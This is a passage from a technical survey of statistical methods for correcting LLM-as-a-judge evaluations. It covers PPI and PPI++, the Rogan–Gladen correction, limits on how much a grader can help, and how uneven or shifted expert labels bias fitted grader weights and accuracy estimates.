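The second experiment estimated the share of correct solutions in ProcessBench, a set of mathematical proofs. The four graders were all Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped after 125, 250, 375 and 500 words of reasoning. Longer reasoning made the verdicts more correlated with the labels but not generally less biased. PPI removes bias anyway, so longer reasoning still helped when the budget allowed it. At large budgets, MultiPPI chose a cascade.

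In the third experiment, small language models debated whether biographies of 524 computer scientists matched known facts. Each trusted label was the majority of five verdicts from a stronger language model, so this experiment doesn't directly test agreement with experts. At large budgets, the 95% intervals contained the true average about 94% of the time. Cowen-Breen and colleagues used the same 250 labels to estimate both *C* and the average. The problem did not occur when the number of labels grew in proportion to the budget.

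Only the entries in *C* that involve the expert label need labelled cases. The covariances between graders could come from all the cases. *Covariance-Calibrated Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Bai and Zhu, 2026) develops this idea for a single predictor. Using all the cases to re-estimate only the variance of the scores would be harmful with a very good grader. If scores and labels were identical, the labelled set would give the correct weight of 1, but dividing the covariance from the labelled set by the variance from all the cases would not. The method therefore adjusts the covariance between scores and labels by the same amount as the variance, and moves both only halfway towards their new values.

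Chen, Bai and Zhu used the method to estimate regression coefficients, such as how house values depend on location and income, and tested no language-model graders. In simulations with 20 coefficients and 50 labels, its mean squared error was 53% of that from labels alone, compared with 98% for PPI++. With 2 coefficients and 500 labels, its error was 104% of that from labels alone. These gains probably won't carry over to averages. The method also keeps a penalty that PPI++ drops, but for a single average this penalty is constant, so it cannot change the estimate. Tested separately, the covariance adjustment reduced the error by at most 0.6% in linear regression and about 15% in a special logistic case, and it increased the error when the predictions were bad enough.

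### Correcting pass/fail verdicts

The correction described earlier for pass/fail marks, which divides by the difference between the grader's two pass rates, is called the *Rogan–Gladen* estimator, after a 1978 paper. Medical researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples the estimator's variance is never smaller than that of PPI with a weight of 1, and that the two variances are equal only if the grader is perfect.

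The difference can be large. For the grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a model that is right half the time, their variance formulas give these results with 100 labels and unlimited unlabelled answers:

| Method | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Labels alone | 5.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 6.5 |
| PPI, weight of 1 | 4.4 |
| PPI++ | 4.0 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than using the labels alone because it uses them only to estimate the grader's error rates and ignores the share of labelled answers that were correct. Dividing by 0.6 then magnifies any error in those estimates. Fitting the model's accuracy and both error rates together by maximum likelihood uses all this information and, in large samples, is as precise as PPI++. Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that the labels can come from a set of answers with a different share of correct ones, provided the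 grader's error rates are the same there.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as graders and a random 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. The 41 to 49 labels alone would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points by the usual formula for a share near one half, so PPI++ seems to have gained nothing from the graders. The graders' estimated error rates imply that they explained only 2% to 22% of the variance in the votes.

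When scores have more than two levels, their relation to the labels can be curved, and a straight-line weight then wastes information. In a simulation with a three-level score, Chen and colleagues got narrower intervals by estimating the average label separately at each level. With few labels per level, these averages would be noisy.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on how much a grader can help when it agrees with the labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model it grades is right. If the labels are pass/fail and the labeled answers are chosen at random, *R*² for a single grader is at most 0.5. The grader can therefore at most double the effective number of labels, however many answers it scores.

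A short argument explains the limit for a grader that fails wrong answers more often than right ones. Agreeing with the labels no more often than the model is right means making at least as many mistakes as there are wrong answers. At least half of the answers the grader fails must then be right. Now let *v* be the share of answers that are wrong, *f* the share the grader fails, *a* the share of failed answers that are wrong, and *b* the share of wrong answers that it fails. The squared correlation is

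*R*² = (*a* − *v*) / (1 − *v*) × (*b* − *f*) / (1 − *f*)

The second fraction is at most 1 and *a* is at most 1/2, so each label is worth at most 2 × (1 − *v*), which is twice the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the limit is 1.6.

Dorner and colleagues also showed that, for pass/fail verdicts, no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels can do better than PPI++.

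A grader that often agrees with the expert labels doesn't necessarily reduce the number of labels needed. If a model is right 90% of the time and a grader marks a random 10% of the answers as wrong, the grader agrees with the labels on 82% of answers and has no average bias. But its verdicts are unrelated to which answers are right, so they save no labels.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the best possible value of a label was below two, often far below, except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, it was always below two. These experiments used models from 2024 and earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

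A grader can do better if judging an answer is easier than producing it. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Using probabilities instead of verdicts also helped. When Llama 3.1 405B graded each answer by the probability it gave to that answer, the value of a label rose for every model tested. It slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate than the grader. The limit also assumes uniform random sampling, but sampling separately within groups of similar cases rarely gained more than a factor of two at the frontier either.

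Combining several graders can exceed the limit even if each grader is less accurate than the model. Dorner and colleagues extended their result to numerical scores for PPI++, but not for every unbiased method. A combined score is numerical, so whether the limit applies depends on how accurate that score is after conversion to a probability that the answer is right. In the table's example, the model is right 80% of the time and each grader is right 75% of the time, on good and bad answers alike.

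| Graders | *R*² | Value of each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| 3, independent errors | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 5, independent errors | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| 9, independent errors | 0.66 | 2.9 |
| 9, error correlation 0.39 | 0.32 | 1.5 |

Making each label worth more than two takes an effective number of about 4.7 graders, which is impossible if the average error correlation is above 0.21. The last row uses the average correlation in Kohli's panel, where even an unlimited number of graders would make each label worth only 1.5. Using a more accurate grader helps much more than adding graders. A single grader that is right 92% of the time would make each label worth 2.5.

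## How uneven label coverage biases the fitted weights

The formulas so far treat the labelled cases as a random sample of the target cases. In practice, experts often label some regions more than others, for example because software reviewers are easier to hire than biologists. As experts label more cases in the same proportions, the fitted weights approach the best weights for the labelled mix of regions rather than for the target mix.

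### Why the weights follow the labelled mix

Graders E and F from the earlier example are unbiased and have independent errors. E's error variance is 1 in software and 4 in biology, and F's is 4 in software and 1 in biology. When the target cases were split evenly between the two fields, the best single pair of weights was 0.5 and 0.5. Now suppose 90% of the labels are in software and only 10% are in biology.

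Least squares chooses the weights that give the smallest average squared error on the labelled cases. On those cases, E's error variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 and F's is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7. With many labels, E's weight is therefore 3.7 / (1.3 + 3.7) = 0.74 and F's is 0.26.

| Software share of labels | Weight on E | Weight on F | Error variance, labelled set | Error variance, target cases | Error variance, biology |
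|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 70% | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.18 | 1.32 | 1.68 |
| 90% | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 1.54 | 2.26 |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.70 | 2.60 |

As the labels become more one-sided, the error on the labelled set falls while the error on the target cases rises. With 90% software labels, the fitted weights are worse on the target cases than a plain average of E and F. They reduce the error variance in software from 1.25 to 0.82 but raise it in biology from 1.25 to 2.26. Separate weights for each region would bring the error variance down to 0.8 in both.

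If E gives an answer 62 and F gives it 58, the best estimate of its quality is 61.2 with the weights for software and 58.8 with the weights for biology. The fitted weights give 61.0 in both regions, which is 0.2 points too low for software and 2.2 points too high for biology.

The same argument covers any number of graders and regions. Let *p*r be region r's share of the target cases, *q*r its share of the labels, and *S*r the error covariance there. On the labelled cases, weights *w* have an average squared error of

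sum over regions of *q*r × *w*′*S*r*w*

and on the target cases the same expression has *p*r in place of *q*r. The fit therefore uses the average of the regions' error covariances at the labelled shares, when it should use the average at the target shares. More labels make the first average more precise, but they don't turn it into the second.

Regional biases distort the weights in the same way. Grader A's regional biases add 24 to its error variance over the target cases, but with 95 software labels and 5 biology labels they appear to add only 4.75, so A looks more reliable than it is. Suppose A's noise has a variance of 20 in both regions, and C has a variance of 36, no regional bias and independent errors. A then gets a weight of 0.59 instead of 0.45. The fit also subtracts an average bias of 11.5 from A's scores, although A's average bias over the target cases is 8. Together, these two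 errors raise the mean squared error on the target cases from 19.8 to 25.7.

Statisticians call a difference in mix *covariate shift* when the relation between the observed features and the true outcome stays the same. Here the observed features are the grader scores and the region, although the weighted sum uses only the scores. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, shows that if a model can't express the true relation, the best fit in large samples counts each labelled case in proportion to its *importance weight*, which is the share of such cases among the targets divided by their share among the labels. If the model is right, counting every labelled case equally is best. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, note that an ordinary fit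 of a wrong model generally doesn't find the best parameters for the target cases, however much data it has.

The result also applies to regressions whose weights don't have to sum to one. *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that least-squares coefficients depend on the mix of cases if and only if the average outcome isn't a linear function of the inputs. If the right grader weights differ between software and biology, no single weighted sum fits both, so the coefficients depend on the mix. Two teams could therefore use the same graders, fit their weights correctly and get different weights because their experts labelled different kinds of answers.

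### When uneven coverage costs only precision

Uneven coverage causes no lasting bias in the fitted weights if the same weights are best in every region and a case's chance of being labelled depends only on information included in the fitted model. Weights that minimise the error in every region also minimise the average error across regions, whatever share of the labels each region gets.

Graders can still be less accurate in some regions than in others. Suppose E and F have error variances of 1 and 4 in software and 2 and 8 in biology. The best weights are 0.8 and 0.2 in both regions, so any mix of labels leads to them. But with 90% software labels, the measured error variance would be 0.88, when over the target cases it is 1.2. In *Models as Approximations II* (2016), Buja and colleagues call a fitted quantity well specified if it doesn't depend on where the cases come from. By this definition,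 the weights here are well specified, but the average error variance isn't.

The conditions can appear to hold when they don't. Suppose E and F have error variances of 1 and 4 in both regions. True quality has a variance of 3.2 within each region, but its mean is 60 for software answers and 56 for biology answers. If the weights must sum to one, they are 0.8 and 0.2 for any mix of labels. But a regression without this constraint also moves every score towards the average quality of the labelled cases, which depends on the mix.

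| Labels used | Weight on E | Weight on F | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 0.64 | 0.16 | 12.0 |
| Biology only | 0.64 | 0.16 | 11.2 |
| Half software, half biology | 0.72 | 0.18 | 5.8 |
| 90% software, 10% biology | 0.68 | 0.17 | 8.8 |

The mixed labels produce larger weights because the difference between the regions' averages adds to the variance of quality. With 90% software labels, the regression scores biology answers 0.53 points too high on average, compared with 0.2 points when the labels are split half and half. Its mean squared error on the target cases is 0.79 instead of 0.72.

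The regression fails because experts chose cases by region, and the weighted sum does not include region. Giving each region its own constant solves the problem in this example. The weights 0.64 and 0.16 are then right in both regions, and the model includes the variable that determined which cases got labels.

When the conditions do hold, there is no need for a special method. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that ordinary maximum likelihood, which is the same as least squares when errors follow a bell curve, then has the best possible worst-case performance. Uneven coverage still affects how precisely the labels determine the weights. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of slides on covariate shift, give a general formula for the extra error. For linear weights and noise of constant size, the earlier approximation *k*/*n*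 becomes

extra error ≈ trace(*M*T × *M*L⁻¹) / *n*

where *M*T is the table of average products of the model's inputs over the target cases, *M*L is the same table for the labelled cases, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. If the two mixes match, the trace is *k*.

When the weights on E and F sum to one, the fit estimates only E's weight, and its only input is the gap between the two scores. Suppose experts mostly labelled answers on which E and F nearly agreed, so the squared gap averages 1.25 on the labelled cases but 5 over the target cases. The extra error is then 4/*n* instead of 1/*n*, or 8% instead of 2% with 50 labels.

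The best weights for real graders probably always differ at least slightly between regions, so a model that uses the same weights everywhere will be slightly wrong. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) proves that covariate shift can multiply the squared error from a slightly wrong model by up to the largest importance weight, even with unlimited labels. In the example, that weight is biology's, 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

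The proof uses a choice between two scoring rules. For example, an even rule might be off by 1 point on every answer, while an uneven rule is exact in software but off by 3.1 points in biology. If 90% of the labels are in software and 10% are in biology, the uneven rule has a mean squared error of 0.1 × 3.1² = 0.96. Least squares therefore selects it over the even rule, whose error is 1. On the target cases, the uneven rule's error is 4.8, while the even rule's remains 1. This gap is close to the worst case. With the same importance weight of 5, the error of E and F's combined score rose by only 23%.

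*JudgeProfile* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that different tasks need different weights. Each of 21 language-model graders judged separate attributes of an answer, and 87 weights on those judgments were fitted to each dataset's labels. Mean accuracy across 17 datasets was 72.0%, compared with 66.5% for graders with no adaptation. Because the baseline had no adaptation, this result doesn't show how badly weights fitted to one dataset would do on another.

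### Regions with few labels or none

A region with few labels still provides some information about its own best weights, but a pooled fit makes little use of it. If 10 of 100 labels are in biology, fitting weights to those 10 alone would give the combination of E and F an average error variance of about 0.9 in biology, by the formula for estimating one number. The pooled fit gives 2.26. With many graders, 10 labels would be too few for a separate fit, and some pooling would be necessary.

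If a region has no labels, the weights there can't be learned from labels. The software labels would look the same whether F was the better or worse biology grader. The unlabelled biology scores can help only with extra assumptions, such as the assumption in agreement-based methods that graders' errors are independent. If E scores biology 10 points lower than F, those scores also can't show whether E is too strict, F is too generous, or both.

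*Overlap* is the condition that every kind of target case has some chance of getting a label. Without it, computing some importance weights would require dividing by zero. Feng and Tian describe this problem as "not fixable in general". Sugiyama and colleagues limit their method to regions with at least a few labelled cases.

The fitting code gives no warning when some kind of answer has no expert labels. It can fit weights to labels from software answers alone, and those weights can then be applied to any biology answer. Using them this way assumes that the graders make the same kinds of errors in both subjects.

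### Labels chosen for disagreement or ease

Experts often label the cases where graders disagree, because the others seem to need less checking. This can be harmless for numerical scores. Suppose graders E and F have bell-curve errors with variances of 1 and 4 on every case. Then the correct score is, on average, a fifth of the way from E's score to F's, whether the two are 2 points apart or 10, so labelling the largest disagreements still gives weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The larger gaps also make the estimated weights more precise.

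The result changes if the large errors mostly come from one grader. Suppose F is exactly right on 96% of answers and off by 10 points in either direction on the other 4%, which also gives it an error variance of 4. If experts label only the answers on which E and F differ by more than 5 points, nearly all of them will be answers F got wrong. F's error variance on those answers is 100, so it gets a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.2. The combined error variance over all answers is then 0.98 instead of 0.80. The weights are biased even though the answers were chosen using only the scores, because the relation between the scores and true quality isn't a straight line.

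For pass/fail verdicts, a good grader can look worse than chance when the labels come from answers on which the graders disagree. Suppose grader H is right 90% of the time and grader J is right 80% of the time, independently. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is right. This is H on 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of all answers and J on 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. Among the labelled disagreements, H is therefore right 69% of the time and J only 31%.

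The log-odds formula would turn these accuracies into weights of 0.81 and −0.81, but the correct weights are 2.20 and 1.39. When good and bad answers are equally common, an answer that both graders pass is good 97% of the time, yet the fitted weights make their votes cancel out. Logistic regression wouldn't give J the wrong sign, but it couldn't find both weights. Because the two votes are always opposite on the labeled answers, the labels determine only the difference between the weights, which is 0.81.

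Labels from easy cases have the opposite problem, because they don't reveal the errors graders make on hard ones. Suppose half the target answers are easy and half are hard. Grader K is right on 95% of the easy ones but only 60% of the hard ones, while grader L is right on 85% of both. If experts label only easy answers, K gets a log-odds weight of 2.94 and L gets 1.73, so the combination follows K whenever the two disagree. It is then right on 95% of the labelled answers but only 77.5% of the target answers. With labels from the target mix, L would get the larger weight, and the combination would be right on 85% of the target answers.

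Buja and colleagues point out that a narrow range of cases can also make a curved relation look straight. If a grader's scores stop rising for very good answers, labels on mediocre answers won't show it.

The problem is worse if an answer's chance of being labelled depends on its true quality. For example, experts might mainly see answers that users complained about. Among answers with the same grader scores, the labelled ones would then tend to be worse than the rest, and a regression fitted to them would score new answers too low. Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, cite a 2004 theorem by Zadrozny showing that importance weights correct for uneven selection if, for given inputs, the chance of selection doesn't depend on the label. Selecting answers by complaint breaks this condition unless the inputs capture everything about quality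 that leads users to complain.

### Graders that abstain

A grader may give no score in some regions. A test suite can't grade an essay, and a language model may refuse some biology questions. So even if experts label every region evenly, the scores available for fitting are uneven.

Suppose experts label 50 software answers and 50 biology answers, and F refuses to score 40 of the biology ones. A fit that drops every answer with a missing score uses 50 software answers and 10 biology answers. With many labels in these proportions, it would give E a weight of 0.70 and F a weight of 0.30. If F refuses just as often among the target cases, these are the best common weights for answers that both graders score. But only E scores the refused biology answers, and its error variance on them is 4. The error variance is therefore 2.23 on average over all the target cases, compared with 1.05 for the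 answers used in the fit.

With three or more graders, each combination of available scores can need its own weights. The best weights for A, B and C were 1/3 each. If B abstains, rescaling the other two weights gives A and C half each, with an error variance of 14. The best weights are 0.64 for A and 0.36 for C, with a variance of 12.9, because most of B's weight should go to A.

Filling the gaps with grader F's average score makes things worse. If biology answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 15 points, a filled-in average will typically be wrong by about 15 points. The fit counts these errors as F's and reduces F's weight everywhere, including on answers that F did score.

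Fitted weights also become inaccurate if a grader later abstains less often. A grader that skips hard cases may be right on 95% of the cases it judges, and its weight will reflect that. If a new prompt makes it judge the hard cases too, the old weight will be too high.

### The bias in an estimated average

Uneven coverage can also bias an average estimated with PPI, even if the weights are right, because the combined score's average error may differ between the labelled set and the target cases.

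Let *y*r be the average true quality in region r and *c*r the average combined score there. If the unlabelled cases have the target mix, then

expected estimate = sum of *q*r*y*r + sum of *p*r*c*r − sum of *q*r*c*r

The true average is the sum of *p*r*y*r. Subtracting it gives

bias = sum over regions of (*q*r − *p*r) × (*y*r − *c*r)

which is the labelled share minus the target share, multiplied by the average of label minus combined score.

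Suppose a single grader scores answers from 0 to 1, is right on average in software and scores biology 0.2 too high. If 90% of the labels are in software and 10% in biology, but the target cases are split evenly, the software term is 0 and the biology term is (0.1 − 0.5) × (−0.2) = 0.08, so the estimate is 0.08 too high. The grader's average error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 over the target cases but only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 over the labelled set, so PPI subtracts 0.02 when it should subtract 0.10.

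More labels make the resulting interval more misleading. If 100 labels give a standard error of 0.03, a 95% interval will contain the true average only about 24% of the time. With 400 labels, the standard error falls to 0.015, and the interval will contain the true average less than 0.1% of the time.

The bias in the average depends on different things from the bias in the weights. Graders E and F have no bias in either region, so weights of 0.74 and 0.26 still give the right average, with some loss of precision. A grader used alone has its weight fixed at 1, but it can still give a biased average if its own bias differs between regions.

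PPI++ usually gives graders weights that add up to less than one, so some of the difference in true quality between regions biases the estimate. Suppose a model is right on 80% of software answers and 50% of biology answers, the grader's average scores are 0.8 and 0.7, and software is overrepresented among the labels. The estimate is then 0.08 too high with a weight of 1, 0.10 too high with a weight of 0.5, and 0.12 too high using labels alone. The weight that gives the most precise estimate can therefore give a more biased one than a weight of 1.

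The formula also works when the two regions are the correct answers and the wrong answers. Take the grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose 80% of the target answers are correct but only half of the labelled ones are, perhaps because experts looked for failures. The grader then passes 78% of the target answers and 60% of the labelled ones. PPI with a weight of 1 estimates the model's accuracy as 50 + 78 − 60 = 68%, which is 12 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true accuracy, (0.78 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 80%.

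*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* argues that when a model's accuracy changes, a grader's pass rates on correct and wrong answers often stay the same, as Rogan–Gladen requires, but the chance that a passed answer is correct changes. In this example, that chance is 75% in the labelled set and 92% among the target cases. But if those two pass rates differ between software and biology, uneven coverage can also bias Rogan–Gladen.

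### Why ordinary cross-validation misses the problem

Cross-validation holds out cases with the same mix of regions as the rest of the labelled set, so it estimates

sum over regions of *q*r × error in region r

when the error on the target cases uses *p*r. For E and F with 90% software labels, it will report an error variance of about 0.96, while the true value is 1.54. Using more labels or repeating the random divisions only makes it more certain of the wrong number.

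Cross-validation can also rank possible weights wrongly. Equal weights for E and F have an error variance of 1.25 on either mix. The fitted weights of 0.74 and 0.26 have a lower error variance on the labelled cases but a higher one on the target cases, so cross-validation selects them even though equal weights would be better. If cross-validation also sets the amount of shrinkage towards equal weights, it will shrink them less and less as labels accumulate, although complete shrinkage would be best for the target cases.

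Sugiyama and colleagues showed how much error this can add in a simulation with no graders. They fitted a straight line to 150 noisy points on a curve, with the target points concentrated near one end of the labelled range. Cross-validation chose whether the fit used importance weights fully, partly or not at all. Over 1,000 repetitions, ordinary cross-validation led to a mean squared error of 0.356 on the target points. When they also applied importance weights to the held-out errors, the mean squared error fell to 0.077, close to the 0.069 they got when they used the target points themselves to choose.

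Comparing each grader's average score on the labelled and target cases may not reveal the problem either. If software and biology answers are equally good, E and F each have the same average score on both sets of cases, whatever the mix of software and biology. Buja and colleagues warn that when there are several inputs, such differences can be almost impossible to diagnose from separate summaries of each input.

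Reporting the held-out error separately for each region is more useful, because it would show about 0.82 for software and 2.26 for biology. But with only 10 biology labels and normally distributed errors, the biology figure has a standard error of about 45%, so it could easily fall anywhere between 1.2 and 3.3. A region with no labels has no held-out error to report.

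## Measured effects of labels that do not match the target cases

Four studies fitted a correction to one set of cases and measured or simulated how well it worked on another. Each corrected one grader at a time, so they test a grader's calibration, not the weights among several graders. Their results still matter for a combined score, because it is also a single number whose constant and scale are estimated from the labels. Komiyama and colleagues applied weights fitted on one test to another, but both tests contained the same kind of mathematics problem.

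### A different share of correct answers

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that a grader passes correct answers at the same rate in the labelled set as in the target cases, and likewise for wrong answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* defends this assumption by pointing out that evaluators usually run the same grader with the same prompt on both sets. The paper compares five estimates of a model's accuracy, each of which relies on a different assumption.

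The last two columns of the table show the five estimates for the grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Half of the target answers are correct, so the right estimate is 50%. Conditional calibration replaces each pass with the share of passed labelled answers that were correct, and each fail with the share of failed labelled answers that were correct.

| Estimate | What must hold | Result if 25% of labelled answers are correct | Result if 75% are correct |
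|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | Pass rate equals accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Labels alone | Same accuracy in both sets | 25% | 75% |
| PPI, weight of 1 | Same average grader error | 40% | 60% |
| Conditional calibration | Same chance that a passed or failed answer is correct | 32% | 66% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Same pass rates on correct and wrong answers | 50% | 50% |

In the study's own simulation, too, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased as the share of correct answers in the labelled set varied. But the simulation kept the grader's two pass rates fixed, so it doesn't show whether real graders' pass rates stay fixed.

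Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, ran a similar check on 9,999 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, changing the share of wins among the labelled comparisons while keeping the target share at about 51%. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 percentage points. Their own method, which calibrates the grader's numerical score, was 14 points too low when wins made up 30% of the labelled comparisons and 14 points too high when they made up 70%. When the shares matched, their method was more precise, with a typical error of 0.9 points compared with 3.2 for Rogan–Gladen. This check doesn't test the premise either, because sampling more wins from the same pool doesn't change how often the grader recognises a win.

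### A different model

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tests the premise. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Two graders, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The true labels came from the answer key, not from experts, so a grader that rejected weak reasoning would be counted as wrong if the model's final answer happened to be correct.

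The pass rates sometimes differed greatly between the two models. In biology, Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. *Youden's J*, the grader's pass rate on correct answers minus its pass rate on wrong ones, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's.

If evaluators use one model's labels to correct another model's score, the bias in large samples is

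bias = (*a* × change in pass rate on correct answers + (1 − *a*) × change in pass rate on wrong answers) / *J*

where *a* is the second model's accuracy and *J* comes from the first model's labels. Suppose *J* is 0.6, the second model is right 80% of the time, and the grader passes 5 percentage points fewer of its correct answers. The corrected accuracy is then 0.8 × 5 / 0.6 = 6.7 points too low. With a *J* of 0.2, it is 20 points too low.

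The table shows the estimated accuracy gap between the models, in percentage points, when Mistral Large was the grader. A positive number means Gemma 3 was better. PPI++ used half as many labelled questions per model as the other corrections.

| Subject | True gap | Raw pass rates | Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | Rogan–Gladen, each model's own labels | PPI++, each model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
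| Mathematics | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.9 |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | +14.9 |
| Law | +2.6 | +2.5 | +12.6 | −13.0 | +1.1 |
| Engineering | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 | −7.3 | +4.4 |

Correcting both models with Qwen's labels was worse than no correction in all four subjects, and the same happened with Gemma 4 31B as the grader. When both models share the same error rates, the constants cancel and the correction only divides the raw gap by *J*, so a gap with the wrong sign keeps that sign and becomes larger. In biology, this turned −12.7 into −12.7 / 0.38, or about −33. The 95% interval for this estimate ran from −49 to −19, which excluded every value with the correct sign.

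Giving each model its own labels removed the false certainty, but Rogan–Gladen's interval in biology was then −64 to +53. PPI++ got the sign right, but its interval of +6 to +24 missed the true gap. The random choice of labelled questions probably explains much of this error. PPI++ gives almost no weight to a grader with a *J* near zero, so its estimate for Gemma 3, 81%, is close to the model's accuracy on the labelled questions. Gemma 3 was right on 77% of the test questions.

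The study recommends checking whether *J* differs between models before sharing labels. In mathematics, this check found no clear difference with about 430 labelled questions (95% interval for the change in *J* from −0.25 to +0.02). The shared correction still produced a gap of −8.9 points between models that were almost equally accurate, with an interval that excluded zero. Failing to detect a change in *J* is therefore weak grounds for sharing labels.

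These error rates also show how much the best weights for the two graders would vary, although the study didn't combine them. The table gives the log-odds value of a pass minus that of a fail, calculated from these rates by assuming that the graders make independent errors.

| Subject | Mistral Large, Gemma 3's answers | Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 3's answers | Mistral Large, Qwen's answers | Gemma 4 31B, Qwen's answers |
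|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Biology | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Law | 0.9 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| Engineering | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

For Qwen's answers, Mistral Large should get about as much weight as Gemma 4 31B in biology but less than half as much in law. Weights fitted to biology labels would therefore be too high for Mistral Large in law. The biology figures for Qwen are uncertain, because Mistral Large marked only about two of the roughly 170 correct answers in the labelled set as wrong.

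The change between models is even larger. In biology, Mistral Large's weight is about nine times as high for Qwen's answers as for Gemma 3's. Both graders passed 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, so they may have rejected the same answers for the same reason. If so, their combined weight should be even lower than the table shows.

### A different subject

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested whether a correction fitted in one domain works in another. They used eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and several kinds of question answering. Thirteen graders stated the probability that each answer was correct. A *transfer* applies one grader's correction from one domain to another. The study has 1,176 transfers, including those from a repetition with a second model's answers.

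All the labels were generated automatically. Fixed rules compared answers with a key or ran unit tests on code. For summaries and questions about common misconceptions, the rules measured word overlap with a reference, and a small language model decided borderline cases. The labels therefore don't measure how experts would judge the same answers.

Each domain had only 40 questions. Afrin and Shihab used 24 labels from the source domain to fit corrections, then tested the corrections on 24 questions from the target domain. For comparison, they also fitted corrections using the target domain's other 16 labels. Temperature scaling fits only one number, while *Platt scaling* also fits a constant, which can move a probability across 50%.

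The table covers the main experiment, which used eight small graders and 448 transfers. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

| Correction | Source of labels | Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.41 | – |
| Platt | One other domain | 0.36 | 34% |
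| Temperature | One other domain | 0.27 | 13% |
| Temperature | Seven other domains | 0.25 | 17% |
| Platt | Target domain | 0.28 | 12% |
| Temperature | Target domain | 0.24 | 9% |

Sixteen labels from the target domain worked better than 24 from a different source domain, especially for Platt scaling. Its constant depends on how often answers were correct in the source domain, and that rate may be very different in the target domain. Temperature scaling has no such constant and transferred much better.

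A grader with no information could state 50% for every answer and get a Brier score of 0.25, and even the best correction barely beat that. The small graders were badly overconfident, and temperature scaling helped mainly by pulling their probabilities towards 50%.

Stronger graders were less overconfident, and a correction from another domain made them worse on average. For four newer graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling from another domain raised the Brier score from 0.30 to 0.32 and harmed 55% of transfers. With target labels, the score fell to 0.18. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling from another domain raised the score from 0.23 to 0.28, while 16 target labels lowered it to 0.18. The Claude result comes from one grader and 56 transfers.

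Afrin and Shihab also tested whether the difference in accuracy between two domains predicts a failed transfer. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and 0.09 for the second model's answers. They derived a test that uses this difference to reject bad corrections while limiting false alarms. The test rejected nothing at the available label counts, and in simulations with 1,024 labels per domain it rejected only 13% of the bad corrections.

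Importance weights didn't help either. A classifier using the words in the questions could usually tell the two domains apart perfectly, so the source domain had no questions resembling the target ones. The weights were almost equal, and the weighted fit had the same Brier score as the unweighted one, 0.36. The *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted labels that would give the same precision, was 23.9 out of 24. The effective sample size can therefore be high even when the domains don't overlap, if the weights are almost equal.

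### A new system answering the same questions

In Landesberg and Narayan's main experiment, five systems answered the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1 nano graded every answer, and GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment measures agreement with a stronger model rather than with people.

The correction was fitted to answers from a base system, Llama 3.3 70B, and then audited on each of four other systems. The audit tests whether the label minus the corrected score averages zero across a sample of labelled answers from the new system. The correction passed for a rerun of the base system, for a version with a different prompt and for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. It failed for a system designed to give unhelpful answers, where the corrected scores were on average 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1.

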